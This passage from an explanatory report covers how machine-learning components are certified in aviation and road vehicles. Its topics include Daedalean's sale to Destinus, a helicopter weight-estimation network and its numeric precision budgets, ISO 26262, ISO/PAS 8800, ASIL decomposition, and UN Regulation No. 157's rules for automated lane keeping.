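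The delay may be reducing safety as well as costing money. If PilotEye works as described, pilots have been flying without warnings that could have prevented collisions. Daedalean uses similar technology to detect power lines. Existing databases can miss these lines, and other sensors detect them only when they are live. According to AIN, about 30% of collisions with power lines are fatal, and Daedalean's test system detected wires at several hundred metres. No one has compared accident rates with and without these systems, so their safety benefits are still unmeasured.

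Destinus, a Dutch-based drone manufacturer, bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Destinus (2026) says the team will continue to work on civil aviation, but ASDNews (2025) also lists military uses for the technology, including navigation without satellite signals, target seekers for interceptors and cruise missiles, and drone swarms. Gouverneur has moved to a post overseeing military programmes. Missiles don't need a civil type certificate, so functions that Daedalean deferred in passenger aircraft may reach service in weapons first. It is unclear whether slow certification had anything to do with the sale.

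### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland, in service since 2020, takes over a small aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated, flies it to an airport and lands it. AirPro News' *EASA and FAA Certify Safety Autoland for Pilatus PC-12 PRO* (2026) reports that both authorities have certified it for another aircraft, a single-engine turboprop. Daedalean had also planned an emergency landing function for 2024.

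Autoland is probably conventional software, but only Garmin's certification documents could settle whether it contains learned components. AirPro News describes it as an approved safety system and gives no sign that it has any. In 2025, when Autoland had been flying for five years, AIN and AOPA both reported that nobody had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. This evidence is indirect, because neither article discusses Autoland. Both articles also relied heavily on Daedalean, which wanted to be the first to have such a system certified.

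If so, the authorities accept a machine landing an aircraft with nobody able to supervise it, which is far more autonomy than PilotEye has, as long as the usual evidence is provided. Conventional software can provide that evidence because it can locate the runway using satellite navigation and a database of surveyed runways, so engineers do not have to specify what a runway looks like.

Aircraft with the right equipment can already land automatically in an emergency, so passengers who wait for a learned system miss only a wider operating range for that function. A camera system could add landings where someone is jamming satellite signals, or at places nobody has surveyed. AIN also claims that cameras would allow more precise landings, since satellite-based approaches can be more than five metres off to the side. These would be real gains, especially for helicopters.

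### A helicopter's weight from its flight data

Helicopters have no scale on board, so crews and systems estimate the total weight by adding up the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel, passengers and cargo. Valot and colleagues describe this estimate as highly pessimistic. A better one could improve terrain warnings and let operators keep sound parts in use for longer. Excluding the network would leave helicopters with the less accurate method.

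The network estimates the aircraft's weight from 14 measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power, taken twice a second over 25 steps during take-off. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the steps in order and carries information from each one to the next. This LSTM processes them both forwards and backwards.

On 2,110 test examples, the average error was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, within the 3% limit. The network also accounted for 84.9% of the variation in weight between take-offs, above the required 80%. The second figure is a better measure of the network's performance. Much of a helicopter's weight is the helicopter itself, so even a program that always gave the same answer could have a fairly small percentage error.

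The engineers made one change for the aircraft that bears directly on accuracy. A standard LSTM decides how much of its memory to keep with a smooth function, the sigmoid, which is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Computing the exponential is slow. The original design also used a function that passes on any positive number unchanged, so the values inside the network had no upper limit and could in principle become too large for the computer's number format. Valot and colleagues replaced both functions with a clamp:

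clamp(x) = max(0, min(1, x)).

This leaves numbers between 0 and 1 alone and cuts off everything outside that range. At each step *t*, the network updates its memory *c* by the rule

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ,

where *f* is the share of the old memory to keep, *g* is the new information and *i* is the share of it to add. With clamps, all three lie between 0 and 1. The memory starts at zero and can grow by at most 1 per step, so after 25 steps it cannot exceed 25. Engineers can choose a number format that is certain to hold it, and the team used a verification tool to calculate similar limits for the other parts of the network.

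Valot and colleagues acknowledge that this change affects accuracy and might cause the network to miss its requirement, in which case they train the altered network further. They give only the final result, with no figure for the same network before the change, so the size of the loss is unknown and may be zero after retraining. Speed was also a reason for the change, so certification is not solely responsible for any loss.

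*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger version of the weight estimator, with three LSTM layers instead of one and 20 inputs instead of 14. It accounted for 84.1% of the variation. The comparison is rough and does not precisely measure the effect of simplification, because the inputs and test data were different, but there is no sign that the team gave up much accuracy with the smaller network.

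The engineers may also exclude conditions for which they have too little data or in which the network performs badly. The system then marks its estimates in those conditions as invalid. When the engineers retrain the network, they limit how large its parameters may become so that their checks of the code still hold for the new version. The best network could in principle need parameters above that limit, but Valot and colleagues argue that training tends to stay within it.

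This work is an engineering study. The team assumed the estimator would need DAL C and prepared much of the evidence for the second half of the W, but describes the result as a starting point for certification.

### How a network changes on the way to the aircraft

EASA wants applicants to show that a network does not get worse when they convert it for the aircraft's computer. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a later change of hardware or development tools means analysing which parts of the evidence still apply. In their 2025 paper, Valot and colleagues identify several places where the network's behaviour can change:

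- **Number format.** Shorter numbers are less precise and overflow sooner. An 8-bit integer can't go above 127, so engineers have to specify what happens when the computer adds 1 to it.
- **Order of operations.** A computer rounds after each step, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Training programs do not always make the order explicit.
- **Approximations.** Software usually calculates functions such as the exponential with a polynomial, and two libraries may use different ones.
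- **Processor and compiler.** Some processors can calculate x · y + z in one instruction and round once instead of twice. The compiler, which translates the code for the processor, may decide whether to use it.

These differences are harmless if they are small enough, so the team worked out a budget for them. Let *f* be the true weight, *f₁* the trained network's estimate and *f₂* the estimate that the aircraft's computer produces. Then

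|f − f₂| ≤ |f − f₁| + |f₁ − f₂|.

The first term on the right is the trained network's own error, and the second is the error that the conversion adds. In the network's output units, the designers allowed a maximum error of 1.0 and the trained network's largest error was 0.55, which left about 0.44 for the conversion. The team did a similar calculation for seven other measures of error and used the strictest limit. That limit came from the share of variation that the network accounts for, and it meant the conversion could change no estimate by more than 0.008.

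| Number format | Largest change in any estimate | Within the budget of 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 0.0000006 | Yes |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit "bfloat", a shortened 32-bit number | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

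The team trained the network with 32-bit numbers. When it ran the 32-bit version on an embedded processor, the largest change was again 0.0000007, less than a ten-thousandth of the budget. Moving the network to the aircraft's hardware therefore caused practically no loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell noticeably only when the engineers also shortened the numbers a great deal to save memory, which the authorities do not require. The measurements cover 4,288 test examples, and Valot and colleagues caution that tests on such a sample might not be enough to verify an implementation.

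In the 2026 study, the team set a stricter target: the aircraft's computer had to match the trained network's output bit for bit. Engineers can then rely on tests of the trained network instead of repeating them on the aircraft's hardware. Eight of the nine versions met the target on the test data. The ninth did not match because its compiler used the combined multiply-and-add instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. Rounding once is normally more accurate, so this version was probably no worse at estimating weight. The same compiler produced an exact match when the team told it to follow the arithmetic strictly, which means giving up that fast instruction.

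The team allowed this network a thousandth of a second per estimate and concluded that timing was not a problem. A version with 16-bit integers needed half the memory of the 32-bit version and ran fastest on the quicker of the two processors tested, but the team doubted that the gain would justify the work of showing that the numbers were scaled correctly.

More of the burden was engineering work. In 2025, the team found that none of the code generators it considered could handle an LSTM, so its engineers rebuilt the network by hand in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software.

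## Automotive safety standards: ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

Carmakers have as much trouble assuring neural networks as aircraft makers do, but they follow voluntary standards. Three of these come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The table applies them to an imaginary camera system that detects stop signs.

| Standard | Source of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
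| ISO 26262 | A malfunction in hardware or software | The processor corrupts part of the image |
| ISO 21448 | A function that works as designed but is not good enough, or that people foreseeably misuse | Low sun washes out the sign |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An error in an AI component | The training images included no signs half hidden by leaves |

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts and extends the other two standards for AI, so the categories overlap. Its introduction, in ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), mentions an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to this controller, but ISO 21448 does not, because the controller needs no awareness of its surroundings. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) takes a similar approach to a system that estimates a battery's remaining charge, applying ISO/PAS 8800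 to the AI system and its models and ISO 26262 to the parts around them.

### How carmakers grade hazards

Under ISO 26262, engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and rate each one for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Exposure reflects how often cars are in the relevant situation, and controllability reflects how hard it is for the people involved to avoid harm. A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), and adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is rated QM, for "quality management", and needs no special safety measures.

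A lane-keeping system that could steer a car off a motorway needs ASIL D, because the harm would be severe (3), cars are often on motorways (4), and few drivers could react in time (3). If the maker limits the steering force so that practically any driver can overpower it, the controllability rating falls from 3 to 1 and ASIL B is enough. The car can then no longer follow sharp bends by itself and needs an attentive driver, although the network that finds the lane is as accurate as before. A car with no driver cannot get this reduction. Aircraft makers have a similar incentive to leave the pilot in charge.

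ISO 26262 suggests limiting random hardware failures to 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL B and C. It sets no such limit for software. As in aviation, a higher level means more rigorous software development.

### Who checks compliance

None of the three standards is law. The US federal safety standards do not require them, and European authorities approve cars against separate regulations. A regulator can make a standard binding by referring to it, and ISO reminded voters on the draft of ISO/PAS 8800 that national regulations may do this.

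Otherwise the industry mostly checks itself. At ASIL D, the person who assesses a system must be independent of the department that developed it, but may work for the same company. Carmakers also write ISO 26262 into supplier contracts, and private firms sell certificates of compliance. After a crash, a manufacturer that followed the standards can more easily argue that it took reasonable care. These pressures can lead a company to leave out a function, but the company makes that decision itself.

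### Software methods that do not fit a network

Part 6 of ISO 26262 lists the methods that software developers should use at each ASIL. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 of them, including 34 for individual units of software, and assessed how many of the 34 apply to a trained model. Some work unchanged, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range. Others need adapting, such as a walkthrough, in which reviewers go through the code together. About 40% don't apply at all, including the rule against using one variable name for two purposes.

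That figure overstates the loss, because many of the lost methods only keep code readable. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard should specify each method's purpose and let developers find an equivalent. But they also found that most of the highly recommended methods that carry over unchanged belong to the lower ASILs.

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, looked at what causes the mismatch. They gave each recommended method a weight *R* of 1 and each highly recommended method a weight of 2, and calculated

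S = (sum of *R* over the methods that still work) / (sum of *R* over all methods).

They did this separately for testing and for verification, which here means checking a design against its specification by inspection or analysis. The results are averages over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification methods that still work | Testing methods that still work |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 50% | 52% |
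| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 26% | 97% |

A network that recognises pedestrians, like one that recognises runways, usually has both problems. At most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods would therefore still apply to it.

Two of the proposals in these papers would have restricted which models carmakers could use. The first, a "decision gate", would have required engineers to write a conventional program whenever they could specify a safety requirement completely and such a program could acceptably meet it. Under the second, developers would choose the most interpretable type of model that is expressive enough to do the job correctly. Both rules make an exception where the simpler option would not be good enough, so neither requires a less accurate system.

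Salay and colleagues also advised ISO to allow machine learning only in individual components. This would have excluded end-to-end systems, including the kind Tesla now sells, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. ISO 26262 assumes that a system consists of stable parts with separate jobs, but retraining can rearrange whatever parts exist inside a network.

These analyses concern the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. ISO revised the standard in 2018 and later added ISO/PAS 8800. One annex of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, and another covers how to identify software units in systems built on neural networks. Requirements for the data make up for part of the missing specification, much as in EASA's guidance. The 2025 survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* describes a wider shift in research and standards towards assurance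 based on data.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to analyse the safety of an AI system's outputs. Because engineers still cannot understand the internal workings of a large neural network, developers need to analyse the system's internal parts only "where reasonably practicable".

### The ISO/PAS 8800 lifecycle

The lifecycle starts with a safety requirement that someone else has written. Engineers carry out the hazard analysis for the whole vehicle under the other two standards and pass requirements down to the AI system. The team then works through these stages:

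1. **Requirements.** The team defines the inputs that the system must handle and translates the vehicle's requirements into ones it can test.
2. **Technology and architecture.** It chooses a type of model and decides what protection to build around it.
3. **Data.** It sets requirements for the data sets, analyses how gaps in them could cause harm, and corrects these gaps.
4. **Verification and validation.** It tests the AI system alone and then in the vehicle.
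5. **Operation.** It monitors cars on the road, and retrains and re-approves the model where necessary.

Throughout this iterative process, the team builds an assurance argument, a structured case that the evidence demonstrates acceptable safety. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that weaknesses found in operation feed into the requirements for the next round.

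Clause 10 covers the second stage, the most likely place for any rule against large or opaque models. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) describes its requirements. The team must justify its belief that the chosen technology can meet the safety requirements. It must then take "sufficient measures" to ensure that the components meet them and to reduce the risk from any remaining errors. These measures can be changes to the architecture, such as a second sensor, or to the development process, such as more training data. The team must also argue that the combination of measures is effective and examine how the model might behave differently on the car's own computer.

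A company can satisfy this clause with a very large network if it has good enough evidence. Where the network falls short, the company can keep it and add protection around it.

### Model classes and criticality

ISO/PAS 8800 does not seem to exclude any class of model or limit how safety-critical its use can be. ISO describes the standard as "not restricted to specific AI methods or specific vehicle functions". ISO also says that the published scope concentrates on machine learning without detailing particular methods such as deep neural networks, but this omission does not prohibit those methods. The standard applies wherever engineers give an AI component a safety requirement, whether the component performs the function itself or protects against other failures. Neither this scope nor the requirements that Hawkins quotes set a maximum ASIL, whereas the aviation draft stops at DAL C.

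ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI and safety in all industries, sorts AI technologies into classes according to how far existing standards can show that they are safe. ISO/PAS 8800 could have used these classes to ban the technologies that are hardest to show safe, but it leaves the classes out, though it borrows other ideas from the report. ISO explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for anyone to write detailed requirements that would make the risk acceptably low. Each project has to make its own safety argument instead.

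There may still be a practical limit on the ASIL a model can meet by itself. Salay and colleagues thought that better training data alone would probably never make a model's error rate low enough for a high ASIL, so they wanted the standard to require redundancy or some other protection. This limit comes from the evidence engineers can produce, and it could rise as models improve.

The standard is more likely to limit the conditions in which a product operates. If an AI system meets its requirements for only some of its inputs, the team must report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can add a sensor or restrict where and when the function works. For example, the function might switch off in heavy rain if the AI system fails in those conditions.

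ISO's permission to use any model may not help a company much if it cannot work out what evidence would be enough. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and that nobody has yet done this for Level 3 systems, which drive by themselves but can ask the driver to take over. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for large language models in cars. For instance, there are only a few short sections on value alignment, which means making a model act on acceptable values, and carmakers would depend on the companies that train the models for much of the evidence.

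### From a missed stop sign to a number

Hawkins, a specialist in safety cases at the University of York, wrote the stop-sign example for the British Standards Institution (BSI). It is a demonstration, not a real product, but it shows every step from a hazard to a test result.

The hazard is that the car drives past a stop sign. Engineers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, a number that Hawkins leaves open. Dividing it by the number of stop signs that a car typically passes in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the engineers next decide in how many of them the network has to find it. They also work out how far away the car must be when it detects the sign in order to stop comfortably on a poor road. The results are three requirements:

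- The network must detect a stop sign, in the right place, in 95% of frames where there is one within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must avoid reporting one in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Hawkins does not show how the engineers arrive at 80 metres, but the figure seems reasonable. A car travelling at speed *v* and slowing at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/2*a*. At 60 km/h, braking gently at 2 metres per second squared, that is about 69 metres. That would leave the system 11 metres, or roughly two-thirds of a second, to decide whether to brake.

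The second requirement still allows frequent false detections. At ten frames a second, false detections in 1% of frames would mean one every ten seconds, so the car must not brake because of a single frame. The first requirement has a more serious gap if engineers treat it as an average over all frames. A network could score 95% if it detected 19 out of 20 signs in every frame where they appeared and never detected the twentieth, and the car would then drive past one stop sign in twenty. Because the calculation started from missed signs, engineers would have to check the result for each sign as well as the average.

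Hawkins next combines the three requirements into one score, the mean average precision. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the network reports. A network that reports more doubtful signs usually gains recall and loses precision. Average precision summarises the two over all settings, and the mean is taken over the types of sign. A detection counts only if the predicted box around the sign overlaps the true box well enough:

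overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box.

The network must score at least 0.90 within specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, damage and obstruction. Hawkins asks engineers to justify that 0.90 is high enough to meet all three original requirements, but does not do so itself. This justification is important because a network can get a high overall score despite doing poorly on one requirement if it does well on the others.

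The data come from about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign on German roads. The car is for the UK, so the team removes signs not used there. It wants examples of every realistic combination of conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, obstruction and damage, giving 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. That leaves an average of about 30 images per combination, or fewer than one for each type of sign. Heavy rain in particular is too rare in the data, so the team adds artificial rain and glare with generative AI and artificial fog with a simple mathematical model.

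The team adapts its model, a deep neural network of the well-known YOLO type, from one used in an autonomous truck. It trains many versions and, from those that meet the requirements, picks one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. Nobody rejects a version for being too large or hard to explain.

People not involved in development then compile separate test data, with extra images of conditions that are hard for human drivers. The car's camera has particular trouble with fog, so the network has to do at least as well there as a competent driver. The chosen version scores 0.90 or better until the artificial haze reaches 0.5, a setting in the image software that Hawkins does not convert into metres of visibility. If real fog can be thicker, the team has to improve the network, add other measures or, as Hawkins suggests, allow the system to operate only up to a certain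 level of fog. With such a limit, the company gives up driving in thick fog and keeps its most accurate network.

### Splitting a requirement between two channels

A network that cannot meet a high ASIL may still be useful in a function that needs one. Under ASIL decomposition, ISO 26262 lets engineers split a safety requirement between two independent elements and develop each to a lower level. If QM counts as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels of the two elements must add up to the original level.

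| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

Each element must meet the original safety requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Engineers still test the combined system at the original level.

If a car must brake for anything in its path, the maker could assign ASIL D to a radar with a conventional program and QM to a camera network. The maker could then use a network of any size and retrain it without producing ASIL D evidence each time. Salay and Czarnecki describe a design of this kind, called a safety envelope, in which a conventional program detects every obstacle, while the network distinguishes pedestrians from other objects and improves the car's behaviour within safe limits. Detecting every obstacle is a stricter requirement than detecting every pedestrian,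 but it is easier to specify because nobody has to define a pedestrian.

The arrangement works only if a conventional channel can meet the safety requirement by itself, and radar cannot read a stop sign. A digital map that lists sign locations could be the second channel. Hawkins mentions using the car's position in this way to judge how likely a sign is. But the map would not contain temporary signs at roadworks or newly installed signs, so it could not meet the requirement everywhere by itself. A maker could restrict the function to roads with a reliable map, but it would then work on fewer roads.

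The conservative channel can also make the ride less pleasant. A program that treats every object as an obstacle might brake for a plastic bag. To limit this, Salay and Czarnecki suggest that the car rely on the network when the network's confidence is high and otherwise fall back on a simple rule, such as treating any object less than eight feet tall as a pedestrian. This approach depends on knowing when to switch, but they warn that a common measure of confidence becomes less reliable for rare inputs, which matter most here.

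*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) recommends a monitor that checks the network's behaviour against written rules and puts the car in a safe state if the network breaks one. It presents this as a "clear, defensible, and auditable path" to certification for the most critical uses. That seems too optimistic for perception, because it is hard to write rules for a correct output. A car stopped in a motorway lane is also not obviously in a safe state.

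### When both channels fail together

Two channels provide much less protection if the same event can disable both. Suppose they miss an obstacle with probabilities *p₁* and *p₂*, and that an event which disables both at once has probability *c*. If they are otherwise independent and all three numbers are small, then

P(both miss) ≈ p₁ · p₂ + c.

If each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if wet snow also covers both sensors in one encounter out of 100,000, that rate rises to 11 in a million. Improving the network would then barely help, because nearly all the risk comes from snow. As with the glare in Pai's taxiway example, a practical test would be unlikely to reveal such a rare shared cause.

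ISO 26262 addresses this objection by allowing engineers to claim the lower levels only after they have analysed what could make both elements fail and dealt with it. They can use separate power supplies and processors. They can also use sensors that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and a radar, because low sun that blinds the camera does not affect the radar.

Using two learned channels is harder to defend. Salay and colleagues suggest training different models on different data, so that a disagreement between the models reveals an error. But two teams that collect data on the same roads may both miss the same rare situation, and both networks would then give the same wrong answer.

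An analysis of shared causes covers only the causes someone thinks of, and two channels built to the same mistaken requirement will both follow it. Redundancy therefore deserves less credit than simple multiplication suggests, but it is still worth having. Even with the snow, the invented pair of channels misses about one-ninetieth as many obstacles as either channel would alone.

### The revision under way

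ISO is replacing ISO/PAS 8800 with a series of full international standards. A publicly available specification (PAS) is quicker to publish, but ISO must eventually convert or withdraw it. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first two projects. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology and any use in a vehicle. ISO had earlier planned the second part as another PAS, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2* (2026), but abandoned the proposal in March.

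The general requirements will therefore be as open to different types of model as the present document is. Later parts will cover particular methods, such as machine learning, and could be stricter. Work began in June on two supporting reports, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026). The second might help companies that do not know what evidence to collect.

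ISO is also preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post from early in the work, the safety company UL expected the edition in 2027 and said that it would adapt Part 6 to machine learning. This could fix some of the mismatches that Salay and colleagues found. The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026) still excludes how well a system performs when nothing is broken. ISO has scheduled a 12-week ballot on that part, starting on 14 October. Comments on a working draft of Part 9, which contains the rules for decomposition, closed in March (ISO, 2026).

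## Automated lane keeping under UN Regulation No. 157

The ISO standards are voluntary, but a carmaker must meet UN Regulation No. 157 to get type approval for a car that drives itself on European motorways. The UNECE forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted it in June 2020 with 42 votes for, none against and one abstention, according to the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. United Nations treaty records show that it came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, including the EU, Japan and the UK but not the United States or China. At first, the regulation allowed cars to drive themselves only in slow motorway traffic. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold such systems in Germany but began dropping them in 2026.

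### What the driver may do

The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake the car once the driver switches them on. In Germany the driver may then read a book or watch a film, but must take over when the system signals. This is Level 3 on the SAE scale for cars, which is unrelated to EASA's Level 3. At SAE Level 2 the driver has to watch the road constantly.

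The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), sets out how the car hands back control:

1. Sensors check that the driver is in the seat, belted and awake. At least two signs, such as blinking and head movements, must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. If they have not, the car gives a warning, and within 15 seconds it asks the driver to take over.
2. The car also asks when it approaches the end of its permitted conditions, such as a motorway exit or heavy rain. Films and games on the car's own screens stop immediately.
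3. Within four seconds, the warning becomes more insistent and includes something the driver can feel, such as vibration.
4. If the driver has not responded after at least ten seconds, the car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop.

The car must keep driving safely during those ten seconds, except after a severe failure. In that time it covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. A maker therefore can't claim a lower ASIL by assuming that the driver is attentive.

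### From 60 to 130 km/h

The original text, published as *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) in the Official Journal of the European Union, set tight conditions:

- The system could drive at no more than 60 km/h.
- It could be fitted only to passenger cars.
- It could operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.
- It had to stay in its lane, even when swerving to avoid a crash.
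- Its sensors had to see at least 46 metres ahead.

The system's speed limit confined it to traffic jams and other slow traffic on motorways. Not all of the conditions were for safety. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group left out lorries and buses to finish on time. A later amendment added them.

Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h in September 2020, before the regulation came into force. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists China, France, Italy, the UK and others as broadly supportive. UNECE's forum adopted the higher limit in June 2022, together with automatic lane changes, and it took effect in January 2023.

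The higher speed came with a new requirement that a system driving faster than 60 km/h be able to change lanes by itself when the driver fails to respond, so that it can stop somewhere safer than the middle of fast traffic. Changing lanes requires good sensors to the side and rear. The car must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the most the regulation allows before braking counts as an emergency, takes about 28 metres from 60 km/h and 130 metres from 130 km/h. The forward sensors therefore have to detect vehicles several times as far away at the higher speed.

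The rules also require less of the car at higher speeds. If a pedestrian crosses the road in plain view, the car must avoid a collision at up to 60 km/h. Above that, it only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". Regulators extended the operating range to higher speeds partly by accepting a weaker requirement there.

Later amendments have both loosened and tightened the rules. One adopted in 2025, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), allows ordinary lane changes only on roads where the system can judge and handle the speed of vehicles approaching from behind. The system must also obey local traffic rules, and the manufacturer must declare the countries for which its compliance has been assessed. Approval in Germany therefore does not by itself allow a driver in France to stop watching the road.

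### Which collisions the car must avoid

Under the regulation, the car must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", but it does not have to avoid every collision. The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. For some common situations, the regulation defines this benchmark with numbers.

Suppose the car is driving itself at 60 km/h and another car, doing 40 km/h, cuts in from the next lane. The deciding moment is when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. If the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then, the car must avoid a collision whenever

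time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. The time to collision is the gap divided by *v*. The 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and the 0.35 is a delay in seconds before the brakes take effect.

Here the closing speed *v* is 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres per second, so the limit is 0.46 + 0.35 = 0.81 seconds. At that speed, this is a gap of 4.5 metres. The car closes 1.9 metres of the gap before the brakes take effect and 2.6 metres while slowing to the other car's speed. If the gap is any larger, a collision would breach the regulation. The table gives the result for other speeds.

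| Speed of the automated car | Speed of the car cutting in | Time to collision | Gap above which it must avoid a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 50 km/h | 0.58 s | 1.6 m |
| 60 km/h | 40 km/h | 0.81 s | 4.5 m |
| 60 km/h | 20 km/h | 1.28 s | 14.2 m |
| 130 km/h | 80 km/h | 1.51 s | 20.9 m |

At 60 km/h, the automated car must normally stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front. If a car 4.5 metres long merges into the middle of that space, about 11 metres separate it from the automated car. The automated car must avoid a collision if the merging car is doing 40 km/h, but the regulation's formula does not cover the case where the merging car is doing 20 km/h.

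For situations where the regulation gives no specific formula, it provides two models of a careful driver as guidance. A crash counts as preventable if the simulated driver avoids it.

The driver in the first model can only brake. The driver notices the other car when it has strayed 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches full braking 0.6 seconds later. In the example, the driver needs a gap of about 10 metres when first noticing the other car to avoid a collision. If that car has an ordinary width and drifts sideways at 1 metre per second, the gap shrinks to about 6 metres by the time its tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. Under the formula, the automated car must avoid a collision with a gap of 4.5 metres at that point, so in this case it has to do slightly better than the model driver.

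The second model simulates a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to the risk. The model checks whether the other car will enter the lane before the automated car has passed it. If so, it compares the gap with the distances needed for comfortable braking (4 m/s²) and hard braking (6 m/s²). With the automated car at 60 km/h and the other car at 40 km/h, the simulated driver starts to slow down at a gap of about 42 metres and brakes at the full comfortable rate from about 29 metres. Harder braking begins only below 8 metres.

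These rules are precise enough that *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, by Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, outlines how to add a compliant car to a traffic simulator. But no formula can ensure that a camera will detect another car in time. The approval authority reviews the maker's safety documents, checks that the maker followed its declared process, and runs tests on a track and on public roads. After approval, the maker remains responsible for the system's safety.

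The requirements mostly concern how the car behaves, whatever software drives it. A maker whose system keeps learning in service has to document how it processes the data, whereas EASA's draft rule would bar such learning from safety-related aircraft systems. The requirements give makers no reason to use a smaller or less accurate network, but approval did limit where and how fast the car could drive itself.

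UNECE's newest rules rely less on fixed conditions. In June 2026 it adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to present a safety case and run a safety management system.

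### The cars that went on sale

Honda's traffic-jam system, which could drive at up to about 50 km/h, was the first of its kind. The Japanese government approved it under national rules in November 2020, shortly before the UN regulation took effect. From March 2021 Honda leased 100 Legend saloons equipped with it, too limited a release to show much about demand.

Mercedes-Benz followed with Drive Pilot, an option on the S-Class and the electric EQS, and BMW with Personal Pilot L3 on the 7 Series.

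| System | Where | Top speed | Other limits | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive Pilot | Germany | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h | Motorways | About €6,000–7,000 |
| Drive Pilot | Parts of California and Nevada | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Certain motorway sections, clear daylight | $2,500 a year, plus the hardware |
| Personal Pilot L3 | Germany | 60 km/h | No roadworks, toll plazas, rain or temperatures below 3 °C | €6,000 |

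The American details come from TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. BMW's system did work at night, which BMW Group promoted as a selling point in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023). Neither company seems to have published how many customers bought its system.

From January 2023 the regulation allowed speeds up to 130 km/h, yet BMW launched a 60 km/h system in March 2024, and Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot went no faster than 95 km/h. The American version of Drive Pilot was similarly slow, although the UN regulation doesn't apply in the United States. The legal limit therefore explains the low top speeds of the earliest systems but not those of the later ones.

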